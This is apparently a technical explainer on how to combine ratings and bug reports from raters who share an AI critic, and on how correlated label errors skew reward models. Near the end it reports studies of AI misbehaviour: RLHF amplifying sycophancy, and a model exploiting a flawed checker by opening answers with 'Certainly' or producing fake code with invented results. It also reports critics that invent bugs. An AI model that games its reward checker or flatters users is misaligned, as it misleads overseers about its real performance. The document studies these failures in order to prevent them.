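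4. Treat the strongest pattern as quality and weight the judges by their loadings on it.

The Ising model described earlier also represents links between judges, but it has no separate factor for a bias they all share. Yes-or-no labels and preferences need a different version, CARE-Tensor. It sorts the judges into three groups whose scores are independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then uses how the three groups' scores vary together to estimate the average scores for each combination of quality (high or low) and confounder (present or absent).

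Zhao and colleagues tested the methods with 11 to 20 AI models as judges. CARE had lower errors than every alternative they tried on all six datasets with numerical scores. The accuracies below are for three of the six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | CARE, score version | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
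| Which answer is more helpful | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Which Reddit reply people preferred | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |

CARE-Tensor was more accurate than a majority vote on all six datasets, but the score version was less accurate than a majority vote on three of them. On the second dataset, Dawid-Skene was barely more accurate than chance, perhaps because it treated a shared bias as skill.

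The fourth step is the weak point for assisted raters, because quality may not be their strongest shared influence. The example panel's raters agree with the critic more often than with the truth, so CARE could treat the critique's influence as quality and weight raters by how closely they follow the critique. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a few items with human ratings to identify the quality factor when it may not be the strongest.

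Known answers don't help if quality and the critique affect the raters in the same proportions. The proof behind the score version assumes that quality and the confounders affect different judges in clearly different proportions. In the example panel, every rater responds to quality as strongly as the others do, and the same is true of the critique, so the two influences can't be told apart. To separate them, a developer could leave some raters unassisted or give raters critiques from different critics. As with the Ising model, the raters would also need to judge many of the same items.

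### What votes alone cannot identify

Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that scores alone may not reveal which shared tendency is the right one. For example, one judge might respond only to accuracy and another only to length, in answers where accuracy and length vary equally and independently. If the judges swapped roles, the scores would have exactly the same statistical pattern, so nobody could tell from the scores which judge to trust, even with unlimited answers. If accuracy varied more than length, CARE could pick the stronger pattern, but linking that pattern to accuracy would still require assuming that quality produces the stronger pattern.

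An experiment can break the tie. If the developer makes an answer longer without changing its content, the length judge's score will change and the accuracy judge's will not. VoirDire, which Shin and Sala named after the questioning of potential jurors, turns this into an aggregation method:

1. Make altered copies of some items by changing the formatting, removing redundant words or swapping the order of the two outputs. Discard copies that fail automatic checks for changed content.
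2. Have the same judges score the originals and the copies, and record how much each judge's score changes.
3. Combine the changes into a matrix G, which shows how strongly each judge reacts and which judges react together.
4. Reduce the corresponding patterns in all the scores, most of all the pattern that reacted most strongly.
5. Choose weights for the judges that preserve differences between items but give little influence to the altered features.

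If x is the list of judges' scores for one item, the fourth step is

adjusted x = x − α × Gx / (largest eigenvalue of G),

where α is between 0 and 1. In the two-judge example, suppose the longer copies raise the length judge's score by 2 points and leave the accuracy judge's unchanged. G then has a single non-zero entry, 2² = 4, which is also its largest eigenvalue. With α = 1, the adjustment removes the length judge's score entirely and keeps the accuracy judge's. With α = 0.5, it halves the length judge's score.

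Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on twelve datasets, again with 11 to 20 AI judges. It did better than all the alternatives, including CARE, on eleven. With 32 altered copies for each kind of change, on average its error on numerical scores was 7.4% lower than the best alternative's for each dataset, and its accuracy on labels and preferences was 2.2 percentage points higher. The largest improvement in accuracy was from 60.5% to 65.8%. On toxic comments it was slightly less accurate than CARE (73.9% compared with 74.7%).

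The altered copies can be made without knowing the correct answers, but Shin and Sala used a labelled validation set to choose which kinds of change to use and how strongly to adjust the scores. The copies can still help when they don't match a bias exactly. For instance, calibrating on answers with added icons or numbered sections kept more than 70% of the benefit on answers with other decorative formatting.

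To apply the method to assisted raters, a developer would alter the critique instead of the output. They could make the same critique longer or more confident and see whose labels change. Reversing its verdict would be a poor test of bias, because a correct verdict contains real information that raters should use. People may remember items they have already judged, so the developer would need to assign the two versions to different raters at random and compare averages. As with CARE, raters must differ in their sensitivity. If they all react equally, the adjustment weakens the signal of quality along with the bias.

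### Choosing the next check

When a label is doubtful, a developer can also pay for another judgment, but it may not help if the new judge has the same bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a method for deciding what to do next. It starts with a provisional label and chooses among five actions:

- *accept* the label;
- *inspect* it, by asking another judge whether it is right;
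- *relabel* the item, by asking for a new label, which replaces the current one if they differ;
- *arbitrate*, by paying for a more reliable final decision;
- leave the item *unresolved*.

JABER keeps a joint probability for two unknowns: whether the current label is correct, and whether a shared bias is affecting the judges. With one possible bias, this gives four combinations. The bias stays the same throughout the work on an item, as a critique would if every judge read it. The probability that an inspector supports the label is

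P(support) = sigmoid(w + bias) if the label is correct, and sigmoid(−w + bias) if it is wrong,

where w measures how well inspectors can tell right from wrong, and the bias term is zero if no bias is present.

Let w be 1 and an active bias add 2 in favour of the label. Inspectors then support a correct label sigmoid(1) = 73% of the time when the bias is absent, and a wrong label sigmoid(−1 + 2) = 73% of the time when it is present, so inspection can't distinguish these two cases. Suppose the label starts with a 60% chance of being correct and the bias with a 50% chance of being present. After ten inspections, seven in support and three against, the joint calculation still gives the label about a 60% chance of being correct. A method that ignores bias and treats the inspections as independent would give 98.8%.

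In practice, collecting more judgments does not always help. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons of AI answers, Yang and colleagues found that further AI judges supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones. Because these rates were nearly equal, buying more of those judgments would have wasted money.

Relabelling can help if the bias affects it less. Suppose a person who writes a new label is somewhat more reliable (w = 1.5) and the bias adds only 0.5. They agree with a correct, unbiased label 82% of the time and with a wrong label that the bias favours 27% of the time. If the original label has a 60% chance of being correct, agreement raises that chance to 82%. If the new label differs, it replaces the original and has a 73% chance of being correct.

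Whether relabelling is worthwhile depends on the costs. If a wrong final label costs 20 times as much as an inspection, accepting a label that is 60% likely to be correct has an expected cost of 0.4 × 20 = 8 inspections. Relabelling first reduces the expected cost of errors to about 4.3, so it is worthwhile if the new label costs less than 3.7 inspections. JABER compares such options several steps ahead and repeats the comparison after each result.

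Separate probabilities for correctness and bias would not be enough. Suppose each is 50%. If wrong labels nearly always occur with an active bias, and correct labels with no bias, inspection is useless and relabelling may be the best choice. If the pairing is reversed, inspection works very well.

In simulations of 25 settings with high penalties for errors, JABER's expected total cost was 0.6% to 13.2% lower than that of a version with separate probabilities, and 4.65% lower on average. In another simulation, its cost was 10.05% lower than that of a version that looked only one step ahead, or 3.40% lower when penalties for errors were lower. Yang and colleagues generated both sets of data from JABER's own model, with its parameters known, which favours the method.

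They also ran a small test on 40 factual claims, eight of which had a wrong initial label. The AI judges who inspected or relabelled a claim all read the same background account, much as raters might share a critique, and the account was sometimes misleading. Another AI model acted as arbitrator and searched for evidence without seeing the account. For one claim, about when *The Hobbit* was published, the account gave the date as September 22, 1937, which is a day late. This misled both the inspector and the relabeller, so a wrong label replaced the correct one. JABER gave the new label a 75.6% chance of being correct but still sent the claim to arbitration, which restored the original label.

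JABER and the version with separate probabilities both made no errors on the 40 claims, but the latter used 58 inspections to JABER's 36 and had a 2.7% higher total cost. A method that ignored the bias made one error. However, a rule that used the same joint probabilities as JABER but fixed the order of inspection and relabelling in advance made the same decisions. When the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels were lower, JABER's cost was 19% higher than that of the version with separate probabilities.

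The method also depends on good estimates of how reliable each check is. In a test on health questions, relabelling was right 80% of the time, but the estimate from a small calibration sample was 72.7%, and JABER left every item unresolved. Always relabelling would have cost less when new labels were cheap. For assisted raters, a developer would need items with known answers to estimate how strongly the critique influences inspectors, relabellers and arbitrators.

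### Matching the method to the data

None of these studies tested its correction on people who had all read the same AI critique, so testing the corrections on items with known answers is especially important here.

| Data available | Suitable method | Judges in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only, from a few raters per item | Majority vote, with less confidence than independent votes would justify | People and AI models |
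| A record of which critique each rater saw, plus known answers for items with right and wrong critiques | Conditioning on the critique | None (calculated for the example panel) |
| Numerical scores, plus each rater's prediction of the average score | Pivoting | Unassisted people |
| Votes from a large crowd, plus each rater's prediction of the vote | Surprisingly popular answer | Unassisted people |
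| Scores from the same judges on many items, plus a few known answers to identify the quality factor | CARE | AI models |
| The same judges' scores for original and altered items, plus a labelled validation set | VoirDire | AI models |
| Estimates of each check's reliability, bias and cost, plus a budget for more judgments | JABER | Simulated judges and AI models |

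## Combining bug reports

The rules so far combine every rater's answer to the same question. Bug reports are different because each rater chooses what to report and may never have examined the line another rater complained about. If one of five raters shows that a program deletes the user's files, the program is faulty, whatever the other four wrote.

The silence of the other four is weak evidence, because reviewers miss many bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI code reviewers on 174 real code changes that each contained a known bug, and the best reviewer found about a third of the bugs. Suppose a reviewer finds a third of serious bugs and never raises a false alarm, and half of all programs contain such a bug. If the reviewer reports nothing, the probability of a serious bug falls only from 50% to 40%. Three independent reviews that reported nothing would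 lower it to 23%, but if all three reviewers had copied the same critique, it would still be 40%.

A report of one bug also doesn't show that the rest of the output is free of bugs. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), AI models that examined files with nine security flaws typically reported only three or four of them. One model found 91% of the flaws in files with a single flaw and 39% in files with nine.

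### Three rules compared

Take 1,000 programs, of which 200 contain one serious bug, and five raters who read all of them. Working alone, each rater finds 30% of the bugs and reports a non-existent bug in 10% of the sound programs. A developer could use any of three rules to decide which programs to mark as buggy:

- *majority vote*: at least three raters report a serious bug;
- *any report*: at least one rater does;
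- *verified report*: at least one rater does, and a separate checker confirms it. The checker confirms 90% of the real bugs and 5% of the false alarms.

In the next case, all five raters use the same critic, which finds half of the bugs and falsely reports one in 20% of the sound programs. As in the example panel, each rater copies the critic half the time, including by reporting nothing when the critic reports nothing. The checker doesn't see the critique.

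| Rule | Bugs caught (of 200), no critic | False alarms (of 800), no critic | Bugs caught, shared critic | False alarms, shared critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33 | 7 | 79 | 96 |
| Any report | 166 | 328 | 155 | 302 |
| Verified report | 150 | 16 | 140 | 15 |

Without the critic, a majority vote misses 167 of the 200 bugs, because the three raters rarely find the same one. Accepting any report catches most of the bugs, but two thirds of the programs flagged this way are correct. Verifying the reports keeps most of the real bugs and removes nearly all the false alarms, but requires checking 494 programs.

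The critic raises each rater's detection rate from 30% to 40%, but the five raters together find fewer bugs (155 instead of 166) because they now tend to find the same ones. A majority vote catches more than twice as many bugs as it did without the critic, but its false alarms rise from 7 to 96 because several raters copy the same bug the critic invented. A checker who also copied the critic would accept many of these false alarms.

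### CriticGPT

A critic's or rater's recall is the share of real bugs that they find, and their precision is the share of their reports that describe real bugs. In a 2022 summarisation experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiques helped raters find more flaws, an early sign that a critic could raise recall with little loss of precision. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted raters' reports valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters' reports, and the number of valid reports per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance.

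Two years later, OpenAI's McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. Instead of imitating human-written critiques as the earlier critic had, CriticGPT, which was based on GPT-4, learned from human ratings of its critiques through RLHF. Rating a critique is hard when nobody knows which bugs the code contains, so most of the training data came from code with inserted bugs:

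1. A rater edits an answer written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The rater checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The rater scores several critiques of the altered code, including on whether they mention the inserted bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and the critic trains against that reward model.

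Raters agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a bug to look for. They also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints. Critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that noisier ratings were the cause.

CriticGPT found substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers from OpenAI's usual pool. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's 63% of the time. These natural bugs, which a person had already caught, were easier to find than the inserted bugs and less severe on average, so a critic's recall on inserted bugs is a poor guide to its recall on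 ordinary work.

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus produces more complete critiques but also more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best training data. The example above suggests that the best setting depends on the aggregation rule. If someone verifies every report, a false claim adds one check, and a high bonus may be worthwhile. If the developer counts votes, a false claim that several raters copy becomes a wrong label.

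The researchers also tested teams in which a human reviewer started with a form already containing CriticGPT's comments. The reviewers contributed mainly by checking these comments. They often deleted some and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

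### The answers that raters had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

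The 24% refers only to answers the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, so the difference doesn't mean that the critique made raters four times as good at finding problems. Suppose 1,000 "flawless" answers include 60 that any second rater would mark down, and the critic flags 200 of them, including 48 of those 60. Second raters would then mark down 24% of the flagged answers even if they never read the critique. In that case the critic would be useful for choosing answers to recheck, but reading its critique wouldn't have helped raters find problems.

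Some raters may also have accepted a problem that wasn't there. To separate these effects, a developer could randomly assign the flagged answers to second raters with and without the critique, and verify the problems each group reports.

Another experiment came closer to measuring what a reward model needs. Raters saw two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but showed only one critique per solution, which may not have been enough to catch such subtle bugs. The experiment also used an early critic without the search over candidates.

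McAleese and colleagues did not train a coding model on the assisted labels. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and warned that critics might replace some human biases with new, consistent ones that make RLHF less effective.

### What later code reviewers find

Critics have improved since 2024, but they still find different bugs than people do. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed over 18 months, then asked ten AI models to find bugs in the code as it stood before the fixes. Measured against the list of fixed bugs, no model exceeded 20.8% recall or 8.1% precision.

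Despite the low precision, many reports were true but unimportant to the maintainers. A panel of AI judges tried to demonstrate each reported bug on a realistic input, and confirmed 84% of the reports that matched no fix. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the reports for which both reached a conclusion. But Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers working at their current pace would leave more than two thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least ten years.

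Earlier results show the same problem with using human comments as an answer key. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' comments, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. A critic can also make useful comments and still miss important bugs. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

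A critic's effect on human reviewers matters more for aggregation. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted issues. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it listed. They found a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as developers without help, although ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average. They found few planted issues that ChatGPT had missed and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 for developers without help.

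### Accepted comments and correct ones

The acceptance rate depends heavily on how acceptance is defined, which limits its use as a low-effort substitute for verification. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that programmers in GitHub review conversations adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers'. For suggestions about defects, the rates were 16.7% and 53.7%. By contrast, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that projects had resolved between 55% and 73% of AI comments, depending on the tool.

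Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the final code moved closer to the suggested text. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as resolved once somebody marked the discussion as resolved, which can be done without changing any code. This probably explains much of the difference.

Neither measure shows whether a comment was right. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments to which a programmer had replied. In 114 of them, the programmer had in fact accepted the comment. In 112, the programmer explained that the code was intentional. In only 67 did the programmer object that the AI was wrong. Most unresolved comments had no reply, so the programmers' reasons for leaving them unresolved are unknown.

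A comment's presentation and the contributor's experience also affect whether the comment is accepted. Comments that included a ready-made code change were more likely to be resolved, and long comments were less likely to be. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), comments on newcomers' code led to changes 16% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the most experienced contributors. A developer who treated acceptance as proof that a critique was right would therefore reward critiques for being short and easy to apply.

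### From reports to distinct bugs

A developer who wants a training label needs to turn a pile of reports into an assessment of the output:

1. Merge reports of the same bug.
2. Verify each distinct claim.
3. Grade the severity of the confirmed bugs.
4. Estimate how many bugs nobody reported.
5. Convert the result into a score.

Two reports about the same line of code may describe different bugs. Paina and colleagues treat two reports as duplicates if fixing the underlying cause of either would also fix the other. Their program first compares each pair on six measures, such as overlapping lines and similar wording, and discards pairs that score low on all of them. An AI model then judges the remaining pairs. On 307 reports with 67 matches confirmed by experts, this method found 97.6% of the matches with a precision of 98.8%.

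Prose needs a different test for whether two criticisms match. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of scientific papers and counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. A complaint about a figure's missing error bars and one about its colours would remain separate. Their AI judge recognised 87.1% of similar pairs and 96.8% of dissimilar ones.

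That sounds accurate, but real matches are rare. If 30 of 1,000 pairs are similar, the judge will correctly report about 26 of them and wrongly report about 31 others. Kim and colleagues corrected their overlap rates for this with a standard formula:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The judge's sensitivity is 87.1% and its specificity is 96.8%. In the example, the judge classifies 5.7% of pairs as similar, and the formula recovers the true rate of 3%. The formula corrects the overall rate but can't identify which matches are wrong, so a person should check matches that would affect a label.

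Merging turns five copies of the critic's claim into one bug. The developer should still record who reported it and whether the critique had mentioned it, because estimating missed bugs requires both.

*Verifying.* A claim needs to be tested no matter how many people or models support it. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a security flaw that did not exist. It proposes a practical test as the last step before accepting a report. The test can use an input that makes the program fail or, for a factual claim, a reliable source that contradicts the output. The checker needs to know the claim, but not how many raters made it. If a test is inconclusive, the developer should record the claim as unresolved, since failing to reproduce a bug doesn't prove there is no bug.

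*Grading severity.* Kim and colleagues had scientists judge first whether a criticism was correct, then how significant it was, and then whether its evidence was sufficient. This order saves work because nobody has to grade the significance of an incorrect criticism. Two scientists agreed on correctness for 85.8% of criticisms, but on significance, which had three levels, for only 59.9%. Tufano and colleagues had a similar result when two experienced developers graded the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The developers' weighted kappa was only 0.315, although they gave opposite extremes in just 5% of cases.

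One person's severity grade is unreliable. Developers can define the levels by their consequences, such as "loses data" or "gives a confusing error message", and average the grades of two or three people. They should not take the grade from the critique, because CriticGPT sometimes overstated how serious a problem was.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody reported

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and co-workers with applying this method, called capture-recapture, to software inspections. For two reviewers, the estimate is

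total bugs = (bugs found by reviewer 1 × bugs found by reviewer 2) / (bugs found by both).

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 bugs, a second finds 15, and 6 bugs are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 6 = 50. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 20 bugs, or 30%. If the two searched independently, the second reviewer should have found about 30% of all the bugs, and 15 is 30% of 50. Together they found 29 distinct bugs, so about 21 remain.

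Now suppose both reviewers see the same critique. They still find 20 and 15 bugs, but 12 bugs are on both lists. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The reviewers have found 23 distinct bugs, so the developer would think only two remain. If the program has 50 bugs in total, 27 remain.

The estimate can be too low even without a critic, because everyone tends to find the easy bugs. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method in which some bugs can be easier to find than others, or some testers better than others. These versions might treat the bugs named in a critique as easy ones, but they need more than two reviewers. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four reviewers.

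A study of AI reviewers shows how far off capture-recapture can be. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had AI models review 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 64 of the errors (42.7%). When that model reviewed the same work twice, about half (52%) of the errors found by either review were found by both. If that overlap applies to these pairs, each review found about 49 errors, with about 33 in common. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of roughly 71, less than half the true number. Some of this shortfall probably comes from errors that were hard for any reviewer to find.

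### Making the searches independent again

The simplest remedy is again to ask raters for their own bug reports before they see the critique, as Tufano and colleagues also suggest. The developer uses these first reports for capture-recapture, then adds the bugs that raters find after seeing the critique.

If the raters have already seen the critique, the developer can set aside the bugs it named and estimate the rest separately. Suppose both reviewers in the example copied 11 bugs from the critique, then found 9 and 4 others, with one in common. The estimate for the other bugs is 9 × 4 / 1 = 36, and adding the 11 gives 47, close to the true 50. But the estimate is very sensitive to such a small overlap. If they had found two in common, the total would be 29. Developers should therefore pool many outputs before calculating. The method also assumes that the critique didn't lead both reviewers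 to search the same lines, as critiques seem to have done in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

Combining critiques from different models helps only partly. In Song's experiment, reviews by different models still overlapped by 37% to 46%. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so some of the gain may come from that model's ability. Song also lacked the raw outputs for the same-model reviews, which makes the comparison less certain.

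The developer could instead treat the critic as one reviewer and an unassisted person as the other, but the estimate may then be too high rather than too low. If people and AI models look for different kinds of bug, their lists overlap less than those of independent reviewers with similar habits. Kim and colleagues found that about 21% of the criticisms they compared between two AI reviewers were similar, but only about 3% between two human reviewers and 5% between a human and an AI. Two unassisted people are therefore a safer choice, although they too may miss the same difficult bugs.

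A developer can estimate recall without independent raters by inserting bugs before running the critic. Suppose the developer inserts 20 bugs and the assisted raters find 9 of them, or 45%. If the raters also find 23 real bugs, the estimated total number of real bugs is 23 / 0.45, or about 51. This works even if every rater copies the critique, as long as the inserted bugs are as easy to find as the real ones. If the inserted bugs are harder to find, like those in the CriticGPT experiment, the estimated total will be too high.

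### Turning the bugs into a score

The developer can now add up the damage:

penalty = sum over distinct bugs of (probability that the bug is real × severity weight) + (estimated missed bugs × their average weight).

Suppose a serious bug has a weight of 10 and a minor one a weight of 1. Program A has one confirmed serious bug, and program B has four confirmed minor ones. If the two programs probably have the same number of missed bugs, of similar severity, the missed bugs don't affect the comparison. A's penalty is then 6 points higher than B's, so the preference label should favour B, although B has more bugs. If B also had an unresolved claim of a serious bug, with a 30% chance of being real, its penalty would rise by 3 points and the label should still favour B.

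The weights are a judgment about what matters, and a weighted sum is not appropriate for some flaws. If a program deletes the user's files, the developer can label it as failed, no matter how few other bugs it has.

A fair comparison of two outputs also requires equally thorough reviews. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, unassisted raters found a flaw in 54% of the AI-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Assisted raters found a flaw in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. If a developer compared an output reviewed with AI assistance to one reviewed without it, the first could look worse even if both were equally good.

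## Training a reward model on the aggregated labels

The developer trains the reward model on the merged ratings, and the model applies what it learns to outputs that nobody has rated. A labelling mistake can therefore affect far more than the mislabelled item. The harm depends partly on the form the labels take in training, but much more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Four ways to use the same votes

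Suppose the example panel's five raters compare outputs a and b, one of which is better by the standard in their instructions. Four choose a and one chooses b. Let d be the reward model's score for a minus its score for b, so that under the Bradley-Terry model sigmoid(d) is the predicted probability that a rater chooses a. The developer can train on these votes in four ways, each with its own loss, the number that training tries to make small:

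- *one hard label*: −log sigmoid(d)
- *a soft label*, the probability q that a is better: −q × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − q) × log sigmoid(−d)
- *every rating kept separately*: −4 × log sigmoid(d) − 1 × log sigmoid(−d)
- *a hard label with a reliability weight w*: −w × log sigmoid(d)

The hard label discards the dissenting vote. Its loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, so only the other training pairs and the end of training limit d. With a soft label q, the loss is lowest at a target gap of d = log(q / (1 − q)). Keeping the ratings separate gives the same target as a soft label of 80%, the vote share, but gives the pair five times the influence. It also lets the developer reweight raters later. A reliability weight reduces a doubtful pair's influence but sets no target, so training on the pair still favours an ever larger gap, though less strongly.

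A soft label is only as good as the probability used to set it. The table shows the score gap that each of three probabilities would produce on the example panel.

| Vote | Share of votes | Probability assuming independent raters | Actual probability with a shared critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | no limit | 5.49 | 2.73 |
| 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 3.30 | 1.62 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.53 |

Assuming independence doubles every gap. The vote share is fairly close on split votes but implies certainty on unanimous ones, although the panel's unanimous answers are wrong 6% of the time. The developer can estimate the last column from items with known answers.

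### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose careful raters would choose a with probability P, and each label flips with probability e for reasons unrelated to the outputs, such as a slip of the mouse. The expected label is then

(1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e) × P.

If P is 90% and e is 20%, the expected label is 74%, and the score gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. As long as e is below 50%, the expected label is above 50% whenever P is, so the reward model still learns the right ranking, with a smaller margin. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), preserving the true ranking is enough for the policy to improve.

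Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which random labels replaced some of the training labels. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell almost to chance (53.2%) only when all the labels were random.

A developer who knows e can also undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected loss for direct preference optimisation, and the same correction works for a reward model:

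corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2e).

This equals the loss for the unflipped label when averaged over the random flips. The formula fails at e = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

Errors that favour one kind of output are more harmful, even at rates below one half. Suppose raters wrongly choose the longer answer 40% of the time when they would otherwise prefer the shorter one, and make the opposite mistake 10% of the time. If 30% of careful raters would choose the longer answer, the expected share of labels favouring it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. The reward model then ranks the longer answer first, although most careful raters would choose the shorter one.

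### Shared errors can reverse the ranking

A reward model can still learn the correct ranking when wrong critiques mislead several raters at once, as long as nothing in the outputs predicts when the critic will be wrong. The model combines labels from many similar pairs, and 75% of those labels are right. The shared errors mainly reduce how much information each rating adds. Five ratings of one pair provide as much information as 2.7 independent ratings, so 1,000 pairs with five ratings each are equivalent to about 2,700 independent ratings. Collecting one rating for each of 5,000 pairs would avoid this loss, but the developer could then no longer measure agreement between raters.

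The outcome differs if the critic's mistakes follow a recognisable pattern. Suppose it always misjudges pairs in which the worse program contains reassuring comments, such as "all inputs checked", and such pairs make up 20% of the total. The table compares this case with scattered mistakes, assuming that the reward model fits the individual ratings perfectly.

| | Critic's mistakes scattered | Critic's mistakes follow the comments |
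|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all pairs | 75% | 75% |
| Correct labels, pairs with reassuring comments | 75% | 35% |
| Learned gap, ordinary pairs | +1.10 | +1.73 |
| Learned gap, pairs with reassuring comments | +1.10 | −0.62 |

The negative gap means the reward model scores the worse program higher. The developer couldn't detect this from the labels' average accuracy, which is the same in both columns.

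More data would not help either. With ten independent ratings of such pairs, there is about a one in ten chance that most are right. With 1,000, the share of correct ratings would almost certainly be between 32% and 38%, and the reward model would reliably learn the reversed ranking. Merging the votes into a majority label before training makes the gap larger. A majority of five is right on only 23.5% of these pairs and a majority of 25 on 6%, which gives learned gaps of −1.18 and −2.74.

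*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes a similar argument about raters who work under stress. If stress biases judgments in one direction, aggregation preserves that bias even when the raters' states are independent. The paper offers this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, but the same reasoning applies to a critic that biases all raters in the same direction.

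Errors in real preference data probably depend on the item. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, are noisy, and argues that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. Some of these labels may reflect differences in taste rather than errors. Noise-robust methods can fail when errors depend on features of the outputs. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) found that ordinary training beat a leading noise-robust method in most of the settings they tried in simulated robot-control tasks.

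### What the policy does with the error

Training the policy makes a reversed ranking more costly, because the policy produces more of whatever the reward model overrates. For the usual objective, reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler penalty, the best policy satisfies

new odds of a over b = starting odds × exp(d / τ).

Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt with a good, plain program 90% of the time and a worse program full of reassuring comments 10% of the time, and let τ be 0.2. The reward model trained on individual ratings favours the worse program by 0.62, which raises the policy's share of worse programs to 71%. The reward model trained on majority votes of five raises it to 98%.

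In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. To a first approximation, training makes the policy agree more if answers that agree have a higher average reward than other answers. Such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents the increase. A developer could penalise reassuring comments in the same way, but only after discovering that they mislead the critic.

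The clearest experiments use automatic checkers instead of reward models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add and subtract decimals and deliberately added errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code with an invented result, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. This collapse could occur even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start.

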